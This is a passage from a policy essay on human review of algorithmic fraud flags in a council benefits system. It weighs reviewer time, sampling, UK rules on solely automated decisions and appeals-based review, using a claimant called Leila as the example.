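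The pressure tends to increase as systems produce more outputs. LexBlog's *AI security a human in the loop is essential its not enough* (2026) describes how the reviewer becomes a bottleneck and organisations respond by cutting back review, sometimes informally. Review time may fall from ten minutes per case to fifteen seconds without anyone having decided that fifteen seconds was enough.

Suppose a council reviewer works for seven hours and receives 1,680 flags. She can give each 15 seconds, or give 42 of them ten minutes each. If a tenth of the flags are wrong, about four of the 42 will be wrong, and she will have time to find out why. The EDPS accepts sampling where reviewing everything is impractical, recommends checking more of the high-risk and uncertain cases, and wants the results to lead to changes in the system. But the reviewer may discover a mistake only after it has done harm,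 and nobody looks at the other 1,638 flags. A sample of 42 may also include only one or two people from a small group that the system treats badly.

In the UK, those 1,638 decisions would count as solely automated. This may still be better for claimants than a 15-second human review of each decision, because they would get the legal safeguards for solely automated decisions.

Cohen, Babic and Gerke (2023), in *How AI can Learn from the Law*, propose making appeals the main form of human review, so that people examine only a limited number of algorithmic decisions. An appeals officer could then spend half an hour with Leila. Green objects to review after the decision because it leaves people to ask for help after the decision has harmed them, and many do not know how. If the council has stopped her rent payments, Leila may be in arrears before anyone reads her appeal. The council could reduce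 this harm by continuing to pay claimants during appeals, but it would also pay some fraudulent claimants for longer.

The council also controls how many claims its system flags. If it can manage only 42 careful reviews a day, it can flag the 42 most suspicious claims and keep paying everyone else. Some fraud would go undetected, and the council could estimate how much by investigating a small random sample of unflagged claims.
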